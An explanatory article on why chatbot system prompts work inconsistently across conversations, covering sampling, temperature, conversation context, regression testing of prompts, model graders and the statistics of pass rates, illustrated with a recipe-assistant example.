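# Why a chatbot prompt works in some conversations and fails in others, and how to write and test prompts that hold across dialogues

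## What a prompt controls in a conversation

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and so do many smaller chatbots whose makers never trained one. For example, a recipe website can build a cooking assistant by renting access to an existing model and writing instructions for it in ordinary English. Developers call these standing instructions the system prompt, and they call writing them prompting or prompt engineering.

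Suppose the website's system prompt tells the bot to give one ingredient at a time and wait for the cook to confirm each step. (Researchers built a similar recipe bot in 2023 by prompting alone.) The instruction is short and clear, and it will probably work the first time its author tries it, but it may fail with the next cook, or with the same cook ten minutes later. This is mostly because the reply depends on everything both sides have already written as well as the instruction, and because the model picks each piece of the reply by a random draw.

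### How the text is assembled

A chat model receives a conversation as one long string. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide to a widely used library for open models, explains that every chat model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software joins the messages end to end and adds special markers to show where each one starts and whose it is. The last marker opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The choice of markers is arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different markers, and either performs drastically worse with the wrong set.

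Before each reply, the model reads the system prompt and the whole conversation so far. Suppose a cook asks the recipe bot for pancakes. The model reads the system prompt, the request and the marker that opens its turn, then tells the cook to measure out 200 grams of flour and report back. The cook types "got it". Before its second reply, the model reads the system prompt again, followed by the request, its own sentence about flour, and "got it". If the second reply is about milk and the cook asks whether oat milk will do, the third reading includes those messages too. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the order as [s, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁, aᵢ], where s is the system prompt, each a is a user message, and each b is a reply. The model then produces bᵢ. Everything in the brackets except s is the conversational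 context.

The model has no other memory of the chat. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full history with every request. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic store the conversation for a few minutes so that the software sends only what is new.) A developer can therefore include earlier replies that the model never wrote, and the model will continue from them as it would from its own.

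Because of this, the bot's earlier replies also serve as examples for its later ones. In *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona*, Ross, Muller and colleagues (2023) built a coding assistant on a model not trained for chat. They wrote the opening of a script between a user and an assistant named Socrates, appended each new message to it, and let the model fill in Socrates's next line. This worked because the model continues whatever pattern the text sets up. If a recipe bot breaks its rule once by listing four ingredients in a single reply, that reply becomes an example in the text it reads next time.

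The script grew with every turn, and Ross and colleagues had to drop the oldest exchanges once it became too long for the model. That limit matters less now. Claude Opus 5 accepts a million word pieces, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and a conversation about pancakes is unlikely to get that long.

The model's input can also include reminders from the developer and the model's own working notes. A developer can insert a reminder partway through the conversation, such as a line after the cook's tenth message that repeats the rule about one ingredient at a time. On Anthropic's recent models, the reminder can be a second system message. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, system messages take priority over user messages when the two conflict, and a later system message takes priority over an earlier one. Many current models also write working notes before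 they answer, which the cook doesn't see. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* explains that GPT-5.6 by default keeps using available notes from earlier turns, while its predecessors kept only those from the current turn. Two models with the same visible transcript may therefore have different input.

### Word pieces and chance

The model writes its reply one word piece at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. The software then picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text before the next step.

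A single draw can decide whether the bot follows its rule. Suppose the reply so far is "Measure out 200 grams of flour", and the model gives a full stop a probability of 85% and the word "and" 10%. Usually the sentence ends there and the bot waits. About one time in ten, the software draws "and", a second ingredient almost has to follow, and the reply breaks the rule even though the prompt and the cook's messages are the same.

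Temperature controls how often these draws pick less likely pieces. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the full stop in the example is 8.5 times as likely as "and". At 0.5 it is about 72 times as likely, and at 2 only about three times. At zero the software always takes the most probable piece. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, has one mode that sends the same prompt up to twenty times and reports how much the answers differ, and another that runs the prompt at six temperatures from 0 to 2.

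On many current models, developers can no longer set the temperature to zero to try to remove randomness. Anthropic has rejected any non-default temperature since Claude Opus 4.7. According to an error message quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, only the default value of 1 is allowed. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the setting at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse answers.

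Anthropic's guide notes that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. Parallel processing and the grouping of requests on the hardware can produce tiny differences in the arithmetic. Some services let a developer fix the seed, the number that starts off the random draws, but Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response. Even perfect repeatability would solve less than it seems to, because it would guarantee the same reply only when the text was identical, and two cooks hardly ever write the same thing.

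### Why a prompt is not a program

The prompt for the recipe site can make replies with one ingredient more probable, but it can't guarantee them. An ordinary program could, by printing one ingredient and waiting for a key press before printing the next. The instruction "give one ingredient at a time" affects the model's replies because it is part of the text. If the cook then writes "just send me the whole list", that sentence also becomes part of the text and makes replies with one ingredient less probable.

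*Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary code with prompts. Ordinary code normally gives the same output for the same input, stops with an error message when something goes wrong, and lets an engineer step through it. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and the developer can influence it only by changing the text and trying again. For the recipe bot, the missing error message is probably the worst of these differences. Nothing crashes when the bot recites an entire recipe, so somebody has to read the reply or write an automated check for it. *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024) adds that the randomness is most noticeable in software that must accept whatever users type, and is harder to diagnose there than in conventional code.

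Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, tested ten versions of a request for new uses for a plastic bottle, running each one a hundred times on each of twelve models. Differences between the prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, the choice of model for 41%, and repeating the same prompt on the same model for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4%, the model for 51% and repetition for 34%. The wording presumably made so little difference there because none of the prompts asked for more ideas. Haase and colleagues conclude that a prompt shifts the odds among a model's possible outputs more than it programs the model.

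One of their results does look a lot like programming. When a prompt banned colons, 99.99% of the ideas had none. Some instructions almost always work, at least when they are easy to follow and the model reads nothing else. The ban also had a side effect: the models reused the same stock phrasings, and duplicates went up. But each request in the experiment stood alone, while a chatbot's instruction has to work even after twenty messages from a stranger.

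### The pass rate over conversations

What the author of the recipe prompt wants to know is how often the bot will keep its rule with the people who actually use it. To put a number on that, take a check, meaning a question about a reply with a yes-or-no answer, such as "does this reply name at most one new ingredient?" Write s for the system prompt and c for the conversational context at the moment of replying. Then the quantity of interest is

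R(s) = the average, over the conversations c that users will have, of P(check passed | s, c).

The probability P is the share of replies that would pass if the model answered the same text many times, so it accounts for randomness in sampling. The average accounts for the variety of conversations, giving more weight to common ones. We call a prompt robust when R(s) is high. The following example applies this to the recipe bot with made-up numbers.

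| The cook's latest message | Share of all contexts | Chance the reply passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms the step | 70% | 95% |
| Asks a question | 20% | 80% |
| Wants the whole list at once | 10% | 30% |

The three products add up to an R of 85.5%. An author who tested only with obliging cooks would have seen 95%.

The shares in the middle column depend partly on what the bot says. Suppose the author adds a line telling the bot to end each reply with "Ready for the next one?" More cooks say yes, fewer grow impatient, and the shares shift to 80%, 15% and 5%. R rises to 89.5%, although the bot is no better at handling any of the three situations, because changing s has changed the mix of conversations in the average.

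Chatbot tests often have to adapt the user's messages to the chatbot's replies. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction-following over several turns, plans the user's messages in advance, then has a model rewrite each one to fit the preceding reply, because a draft "may assume things the assistant never actually said". *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a language model to play the user and respond to what the chatbot under test writes, so two chatbots that start from the same scenario can end up in quite different conversations.

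The number of possible conversations also grows quickly. We can sort the bot's replies into three kinds: it gives one ingredient and waits, gives several, or answers a side question. With the three kinds of cook's message in the table, each exchange can go 3 × 3 = 9 ways, two exchanges can go 81 ways, and five can go 9⁵ = 59,049 ways. This count is coarse, since each kind of reply covers an enormous number of different texts. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) represents a model's possible outputs as a tree with a probability on every branch, and a conversation links many such trees.

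Most of the 59,049 paths are unlikely, but one or two typical conversations still don't cover most of what happens. Even if the most likely option came up 80% of the time at each of the ten choices, the most common path would account for only about 11% of conversations (0.8¹⁰).

### Wording, context and sampling

A failed reply can therefore come from the wording of the prompt, the conversational context or random sampling. A wording problem can be small. Ross and colleagues found that their chatbot, Socrates, sometimes answered "Do you know how to reverse a string in Python?" with only "Yes", and that adding the words "eager and helpful" to the prompt made it more forthcoming. A tester can isolate the effect of sampling by sending exactly the same text many times. To test the effect of context, the tester keeps the prompt fixed and varies the conversation, repeating each version enough times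 to average out random variation.

*Brittlebench* (2026) makes nearly the same division for model test scores, splitting their variation into item difficulty, sensitivity to the prompt and run-to-run variability. For a chatbot, the conversation takes the place of the item. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a similar split and shows that averaging shrinks each component. But the average has to be taken over the source of variation being reduced. Repeating one pancake conversation a hundred times averages out the run-to-run variability in that conversation, but it doesn't show how the bot treats an impatient cook.

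The average R does not show this difference. For example, two recipe bots can both pass 80% of the time when the first has an 80% chance of passing in every context and the second always passes in four contexts out of five and always fails in the fifth. If a cook gets a bad answer, trying again in the same context may work with the first bot but will never work with the second.

Real chatbots seem to fall somewhere between the two. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, used a simulated user to continue conversations in which the model's first reply had met the requirement. The model broke the requirement within the next three exchanges in 45.9% of these conversations, and the rate of violations rose from 25.6% at the second turn to 31.5% at the fourth. If each reply had been an independent draw at roughly those rates, about 60% of the conversations would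 have contained a violation. The lower figure means that violations were concentrated in some of the conversations. The rising rate is consistent with instruction drift, in which an instruction weakens as a chat grows longer, but three exchanges with a simulated user are weak evidence for it.

The three sources are easy to tell apart in a single reply but harder to tell apart over a whole chat, because what the model samples in one reply becomes context for the next. If it happens to sample the word "and" in its first reply, that word is part of the text it reads when it writes the second.

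## Drafting a prompt and trying it in single conversations

The obvious way to draft a prompt is to write a few instructions, chat with the bot and fix whatever goes wrong. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people with no prompting experience spend up to an hour each improving a recipe chatbot this way. The sessions took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of the participants had probably never used a chatbot like it.

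The bot ran on text-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family that could follow instructions but wasn't built for chat. OpenAI has since retired it, and some of its quirks are outdated, but the way the participants drew conclusions from what they saw is probably less so.

### How ten beginners worked

The participants chatted with the bot until it did something they disliked, then edited the prompt and tried again. None of them gathered more than one or two conversations before editing. Most declared success after one good reply or gave up on an idea after one bad one. BotDesigner, the tool the researchers had built for the study, had a screen for testing a prompt systematically on many conversations, but no participant used it.

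When an author tests an edit on a single reply, sampling can make a useless edit look like a fix. Suppose the recipe bot lists two ingredients at once. Its author adds a line to the prompt, regenerates the reply and gets one ingredient. If the old prompt already passed 60% of the time at that point in the conversation, a line with no effect would look like a fix six times out of ten. An author who gives up after one bad reply can also delete a real improvement, because a line that raises the pass rate from 60% to 80% still leaves one reply in five failing.

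Even if the edit caused the good reply, the author knows only that it worked in one conversation. The edited prompt may work when the user says "got it" and fail when the user asks "what's next, and how much sugar do I need later?"

Zamfirescu-Pereira writes on a personal web page that participants in the study overgeneralised from single examples and found it hard to let go of expectations they brought from instructing other people. Those expectations may explain much of the overgeneralising. A kitchen apprentice who is told to hand over one ingredient at a time, and does so once, has usually understood and will do it again. One correct reply from a chatbot is much weaker evidence, because the chatbot generates each reply afresh from a conversation that has changed since the last one.

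### Lines that depend on other lines

The effect of one line in a prompt can depend a lot on the text around it. In one episode from the study, the prompt included the line "Are you done?" The bot ignored that line but copied the ones next to it. An author who had tried only some of these lines might have concluded that the bot always repeats lines from the prompt, or that it never does, depending on which ones they tried.

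An author can't tell from a single transcript whether the chatbot ignored the line by chance, because of the cook's last message, or because of the line's position in the prompt. Rerunning the same text, changing the message or moving the line would each be easy to try, but the author has to think of it, and the natural reaction to an ignored instruction is to rewrite it.

The other episode concerned an instruction that began "Don't say...". Telling the bot what to say instead worked only after the author removed the ban. The ban itself probably did some harm, because it put the unwanted words into the text that the model continued, and a model that picks up patterns from its input may then become more likely to produce them.

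This problem is hard to fix by adding lines to the prompt. An author writes a ban, and it fails. The author then adds the positive instruction, which appears to fail too because the ban is still there. The positive instruction works alone, but the author won't discover this without deleting the ban. After a dozen such repairs, a prompt may contain several lines that once looked harmless and now interfere with others.

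Experience doesn't seem to have removed the problem. In a sister paper, *Herding AI Cats* (2023), an expert team used BotDesigner to build a cooking chatbot modelled on the way chef Carla Lalli talks guests through a recipe in the *Bon Appétit* video series *Back-to-Back Chef*. Zamfirescu-Pereira reports that individual prompts for a specific behaviour often worked, but their effect was highly sensitive to their phrasing and position in the overall prompt, and they did not always combine intuitively. The team also found it very hard to get the model to reply that it didn't have an answer. They ended up with highly prescriptive prompts, which lost much of the flexibility that had made a language model attractive.

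### Telling the bot and showing it

The ten beginners strongly preferred giving instructions over writing sample dialogue. An instruction describes the behaviour, as in "give one ingredient at a time". To demonstrate the same behaviour with sample dialogue, the author writes a short conversation in which the assistant asks for 200 grams of flour, the cook says it's in the bowl, and the assistant asks for the milk.

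The preference makes sense if people treat the bot as they would a person. Someone training a new waiter explains the rule and perhaps the reason for it, and would feel a bit silly reading out a script. But a model continues text, so a script gives it direct evidence of how the next reply should look. A script can also clarify what the instruction leaves open. "One ingredient at a time" doesn't specify whether salt and pepper may come together, or whether the bot should say what the ingredient is for. A sample reply in which the assistant asks for "a pinch of salt and some pepper" shows that the two may come together, without any need to define "one ingredient".

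Sample dialogue has its own weaknesses. The model may copy features the author didn't intend it to, such as starting every recipe with flour or repeating the same cheerful phrase after each step. If the cook in the sample politely confirms every step, the sample doesn't show the model what to do when a cook wants the whole list. An author could add a second sample for that and a third for side questions, which is partly why it helps to see how real conversations go wrong before writing any samples.

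### Testing an edit on stored conversations

BotDesigner supported a slower procedure than the one its users followed:

1. The designer starts from a baseline, a bot with a very simple prompt.
2. The designer collects several sample conversations with the baseline, and the tool stores them.
3. The designer reads the conversations and labels the errors, for example "several ingredients at once" or "ignored the question".
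4. The designer edits the prompt and retries a failed reply in place. The tool sends the new prompt with the same conversation up to that point, so the cook's messages stay as they were.
5. Once the retry looks good, the designer tests the new prompt on all the stored conversations.

Starting from a simple baseline keeps the author from writing rules for problems that don't exist. If the bot already answers questions about substitutions well, the prompt doesn't need a line about them, and an extra line could interfere with the others. Labels turn a vague feeling that the bot is "too chatty" into a list of replies the author can check after each edit.

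The last step, running all the stored conversations again, matters most. Suppose the author of the recipe bot has stored twelve conversations and labelled five replies as errors because they list too many ingredients. A new line, "never move on until the cook has confirmed the current step", fixes four of the five. Retrying those replies in place would show the author the four successes. Running all twelve conversations might also show that in two that used to be fine, the bot now answers a question about oat milk by asking the cook to confirm the flour. The new line may still be worth keeping, but the prompt also needs an instruction for handling questions, and the author learns this before any cook complains.

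*Conversation Regression Testing* (2023), a companion paper, gave the idea its name. When programmers change software, they run regression tests, repeating earlier tests to see whether anything that used to work has broken. The conversational version takes sample conversations with a baseline chatbot and tracks which errors persist and which disappear under different prompts. In the paper's version of BotDesigner, a designer can identify typical errors across several conversations and see common threads of conversation as a graph. The tool also highlights the effects of each prompt change between versions of the bot.

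The method tests the next reply to a conversation that has already happened, so it can't show how a cook would have reacted to the new reply. In 2023 there was also little evidence that the method was useful. The companion paper reports a pilot evaluation, and none of the ten beginners in the study used the systematic screen, so we can't tell from those sessions whether it would have led to better prompts.

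The study has other limits. Ten people are too few to estimate how common any habit is, and an hour is a short time to learn both an unfamiliar tool and an unfamiliar craft. Volunteers also have less reason to test than someone whose company is about to release the bot to thousands of cooks. Still, all ten beginners just chatted with the bot when they could have tested their prompts systematically, and anyone designing a prompting tool should probably expect the same.

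### Putting more cases in front of the author

One response is to make testing hard to avoid. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets members of an online community write and revise a shared bot for their server on Discord, a chat platform. Each of the bot's tasks consists of two short prompts, one for when to act and one for what to do. For example, one group told its bot to watch for angry or aggressive language, then act like an old-time cowboy calming his horse.

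Members must press a button marked "Test + Generate" before they can save an edit to a task. The system then runs the edited bot on all the group's saved test cases and shows the new replies, which is again regression testing. It also generates new cases for the edit. Before saving, the member must give at least one of the bot's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. By default, the change needs three votes in favour to take effect, and each voter must first have judged a saved case.

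GPT-4.1 generates the new cases through a chain of calls. It first searches the prompt for a phrase that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwelcome effects on the community, then writes a user message that should expose the problem. The system sends that message to the bot, and another GPT-4.1 call checks whether the problem shows in the reply. Three such chains run in parallel, one for each type of weakness, and a final call picks the five cases most likely to make people think.

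Applied to the recipe bot, the search for ambiguity might pick out the word "ingredient" and produce a cook who asks, "Can I put the dry stuff in together?" The author may never have considered that, and it is hard to say offhand what the bot should do. With BotDesigner, by contrast, designers have to hold the conversations and notice the errors themselves, and they are unlikely to think of a cook whose habits are very different from their own.

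Kuo and colleagues first tested whether Botender's cases were better than ordinary ones. Ninety people each read one of nine prompts, with five cases from Botender and five from a generator that simply wrote relevant tests. When asked which set revealed more problems with the prompt, most chose Botender's. Ratings of single cases differed less, averaging 4.1 for Botender and 3.5 for the ordinary tests on whether a case revealed room for improvement. One participant described the ordinary cases as showing "the bot doing its job correctly", and many prompt writers' own test conversations also show this.

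In a second study, 31 members of six Discord communities used the system for five days. They put 69 tasks into use and saved 800 test cases, 95% generated by the system. They gave a specific case as the reason for 59% of their prompt edits and a general issue for 37%. One member found that the cases showed which descriptions needed more detail. That member's group also hesitated to approve a "gaslighting bot" after reading how it answered people.

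Those figures differ greatly from the behaviour of the ten beginners, partly because of how the system was designed. Voting on a generated case saved it automatically, and members had to vote to save an edit, so a high count of generated cases was nearly guaranteed. The participants were also paid, and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day. Neither study measured whether the finished bots gave better replies than bots written without the generated cases. Kuo and colleagues do show that people will look at many cases when the tool supplies them and requires them for saving, and that people then change their prompts because of what they see.

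Botender's biggest gap for a recipe bot is that its bots read only the user's current message and the channel name, not the earlier conversation. That is enough for a bot that greets newcomers, but a cook's "got it" has no meaning without the message it answers, and many of the recipe bot's failures depend on such replies. Participants noticed the gap, and one asked for a version that could take in "the full conversations". Another had expected a thumbs-down to teach the bot to answer differently, but someone still has to rewrite the prompt. Three years after the BotDesigner sessions, people evidently still expected a chatbot to learn from correction as a person would.

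### Which drafting advice still holds

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish prompting advice for their current models, and much of it concerns questions that came up in 2023. The advice is worth reading with some caution, because the companies seldom publish the measurements behind it. They also revise it from model to model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to nine guides, including one for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 that covers how well the model sticks to its system prompt in chatbots. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also has a section on prompting.

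Anthropic's guide still recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for smoothly flowing paragraphs. But one of the guide's model answers keeps a ban, "NEVER use ellipses", and improves it by adding the reason: a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and won't know how to pronounce ellipses. According to Anthropic, Claude can generalise from the reason to cases the rule doesn't mention.

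Outright bans can also be useful. In September 2026 TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, described OpenAI's advice to give GPT-6 Astra a list of stock phrases to avoid, such as "delve into", because the model tends to repeat them across sessions. The ban on colons in the plastic-bottle experiment almost never failed. So the failure of the "Don't say..." line on text-davinci-002 is weak evidence about whether a current model can obey a ban. Positive wording has a more basic advantage that depends little on the model. "Give one ingredient and wait" describes the reply the author wants, while "Don't overwhelm the cook" rules out an indefinite range of replies without picking one.

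Emphatic wording in prompts has become somewhat less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for a model that GPT-6 has since overtaken, reserves words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for things that must hold without exception, such as safety rules. For judgement calls, it recommends rules that help the model decide. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so they may overuse a tool if told in capitals to use it.

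Advice on sample dialogue depends on what the examples are for. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and asks for enough variety that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* is more reserved, saying that examples aren't always necessary and that recent models pay very close attention to their details. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists "give Claude examples" among practices that have become myths, but this refers to examples of how to use software tools, which confined the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. A recipe bot's author usually wants a narrow range, so two or three varied samples, one of them with an impatient cook, still seem worth including if the bot's manner is hard to describe.

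The clearest change is in length. Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the deleted text repeated instructions, which earlier models had sometimes needed. Some of it contradicted other text. In the company's own transcripts, a single request could both ask for appropriate documentation and ban comments outright. Claude could generally work out what the user meant but had to think harder to do it. As in the "Don't say..." episode, though in a milder form, old lines interfered with new ones, and deleting them solved the problem. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI likewise recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome, without instructions carried over from older models.

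It is uncertain how far this applies to a chatbot for strangers, because Anthropic's result comes from coding tasks, where the surrounding code provides plenty of evidence of what is wanted. The rule about one ingredient at a time differs from how recipes are normally written, so a model is unlikely to follow it unless the prompt states it. An author can test which lines are needed by deleting them one at a time and rerunning the stored conversations. Anthropic advises developers to test a technique described for one model against their own evaluations before using it on another.

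A draft for the recipe bot that follows the advice might read:

> Help the cook make the recipe below. Give one ingredient with its amount, then wait until the cook confirms it before giving the next. The cook is listening from across the kitchen and can measure only one thing at a time. If the cook asks a question, answer it and stay on the same step. If the cook asks for the whole list, give it once, then return to single ingredients.

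The last sentence settles a case that the original instruction left open, so it changes what counts as a good reply. Under the check used so far, "does this reply name at most one new ingredient?", the bot would lose marks for giving an impatient cook the list, although the prompt now tells it to. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* asks developers to have success criteria and a way to test against them before they start improving a prompt. In practice the criteria and the prompt tend to develop together, since the recipe bot's author may not realise that the impatient cook needs a rule until one turns up in a test. But whenever the intended behaviour changes, the check has to change too, or the better prompt will get the lower score.

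## Measuring how often a prompt works

Many first-draft prompts contain a line like "be friendly and don't overwhelm the user". Nobody can compute a pass rate for that line as written, because two people may disagree about whether the same reply is overwhelming. The prompt's author first has to decide what counts as overwhelming the user, then write that down as checks.

### From an instruction to checks

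For the recipe bot, the line might turn into these checks:

| Check | What it takes to decide |
| --- | --- |
| The reply has at most 60 words | Code |
| The reply names at most one new ingredient | Code, plus the recipe's ingredient list |
| The bot moves on only after the cook confirms the step | Judgement |
| If the cook asked a question, the reply answers it | Judgement |
| The reply shows no impatience with the cook | Judgement |

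Even a check as simple as counting ingredients can go wrong. A crude program finds both butter and milk in "buttermilk". It may also mark "stir the milk into the flour" as a failure for naming two ingredients, although the cook measured the flour two steps earlier.

The last three checks depend on understanding the conversation. "It's in the bowl" confirms a step and "hang on" doesn't, but no list of phrases will cover everything cooks type. Some checks, such as the second, need both code and judgement. Code can count the ingredients, but it takes judgement to decide whether "what else goes in?" is a request for the whole list, which the draft prompt allows.

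A bot could pass all five checks and still be tiresome to talk to, so the author should keep reading some transcripts. But fixed checks let the author compare two versions of a prompt by the same standard, which is hard to do with general impressions.

Language models can do part of this work. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that derives tests from the prompt itself. One model call describes what a valid input looks like, and another extracts a list of output rules. The tool then turns each rule into its opposite, writes test inputs from both versions, runs them on several models and has another model grade the outputs. For example, one prompt instructs the model to return only the tag for a word's part of speech. The opposite rule is to return the tag along with the name of the part of speech. One test written from that rule uses the word "play", which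 presumably invites an explanation because it can be a noun or a verb.

Across 22 prompts and four models, these tests produced more rule-breaking outputs than tests that GPT-5 wrote without the extracted rules. Tests from the inverse rules did better than tests from the rules themselves on every model. About 89% of the extracted rules were actually in the prompt. Many of the others came from a prompt for sorting news articles, where the model had invented rules for cases the prompt didn't cover, such as an article that fits two categories. A prompt's author can use invented rules like these to find gaps in the prompt.

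PromptPex grades whether an output follows the prompt's rules, so a wrong tag passes as long as the output is only a tag. Its grader doesn't receive the input. Sharma and colleagues exclude prompts for multi-turn conversations because the tool treats each output as independent of earlier ones. The recipe bot's author can still borrow the inverse rules, but has to turn them into conversations. The inverse of "wait until the cook confirms it" is to move on without confirmation. A test could try to trigger that by having the cook answer the request for flour with "mmm, I can't wait for these".

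### Programs, people and models as graders

A program costs little to run and returns the same result every time, but it can only apply checks that someone can write as code. People can judge whether a reply answered a question, but they are slow and don't always agree. A model grader is a second language model that reads the transcript and the check, then returns pass or fail. It can grade thousands of replies, so the main question is how often it is wrong.

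The usual test is to have people and the model grade the same replies. Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is. Suppose two graders each pass 90 replies out of 100. Even if they chose their failures at random, they would agree on about 82 replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two graders agree on 88 replies, κ is only 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

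How often graders agree depends a lot on the question. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two people labelled chatbots' responses to a user who had disagreed with the chatbot. They agreed on 77.5% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.58. On whether the chatbot had explicitly apologised, kappa was 0.91. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people graded each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, a model grader's agreement with the people was 0.93 on a two-way question and 0.63 on a rating scale. Some of that gap is due to chance, since graders are more likely to match by luck with two options than with several.

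Specific criteria seem to help model graders agree with people. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, six model graders applied written criteria and agreed with people at kappas of 0.77 to 0.87 over 1,712 gradings. By contrast, in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025), small models scored whole dialogues on qualities such as empathy and trust, and their scores correlated only modestly with human scores.

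The hardest test of grading here is probably *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). It contains 318 simulated call-centre dialogues for airlines, healthcare and insurance, averaging 16.6 turns. Yang and colleagues secretly changed some of the assistant's guidelines before each conversation and gave the grader the originals, so they knew where each violation was. For every assistant turn, the grader had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the assistant had broken it.

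GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, but it got every turn right in only 28% to 47% of conversations. One mistake is enough to fail a conversation on this second measure, even in a long transcript. Gemini 3 Pro caught more than 90% of violations, but its best result for whole conversations was 57%.

GPT-5 was too strict with some good turns. For example, it expected the user to say yes before the assistant moved on, though no guideline required this. It was too lenient with some bad turns, accepting an assistant that kept talking when it should have transferred the caller to a person. In 70% of the missed violations that Yang and colleagues reviewed, GPT-5 had matched the turn to the wrong guideline. Giving the grader one check at a time would probably avoid some of these mistakes, although the study didn't test this. The scores also understate what a current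 grader can do on ordinary failures, because the study kept only violations that another model grader had missed, and because newer models have since overtaken both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A good grader also needs a check for each behaviour that matters, or failures can go unrecorded. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an ordering chatbot for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 test conversations, while the automated gate flagged none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The gate did not use those scores and failed a conversation only if it crashed or failed a hard-coded test.

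An author who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. Suppose the grader catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If 5% of replies are bad, it fails 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75% of all replies, and more than half of those are fine. The author can recover the true failure rate by working backwards:

(8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 5%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this correction breaks down when the gate reports no failures. It also depends on error rates that the author can learn only by grading some replies by hand, including enough bad ones.

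### What twenty runs can tell you

Suppose the grader is perfect and the recipe bot passes a check in 18 of 20 independent runs. The usual 95% confidence interval is 90% ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), which runs from 77% to 103%. If the bot passes all 20 runs, the same formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the bot could never fail.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow on small tests. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

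[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 18 passes in 20 runs, it goes from about 70% to 97%. At the lower end, the bot breaks its rule in three replies out of ten. At the upper end, it does so in about one out of thirty.

A bot that has no failures in 20 runs could still have a failure rate of about 14%, since a bot with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 clean runs to bring the limit down to 1%.

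Small failure rates add up over a conversation. If the bot keeps a rule in 98% of its replies and each reply is independent, only about 55% of 30-reply conversations will have no failures (0.98³⁰). For 95% of them to have no failures, the bot would have to keep the rule in about 99.8% of its replies.

Comparing two prompts takes even more runs. To tell a pass rate of 95% from one of 90%, the author needs about 430 independent runs per prompt. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there isn't one. The number comes from

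n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05².

Telling an 80% success rate from a 60% one takes only about 80 runs per prompt, because the number of runs needed falls with the square of the difference. A prompt's author can detect a large improvement with a modest number of runs, but twenty are too few to show whether adding one adjective helped.

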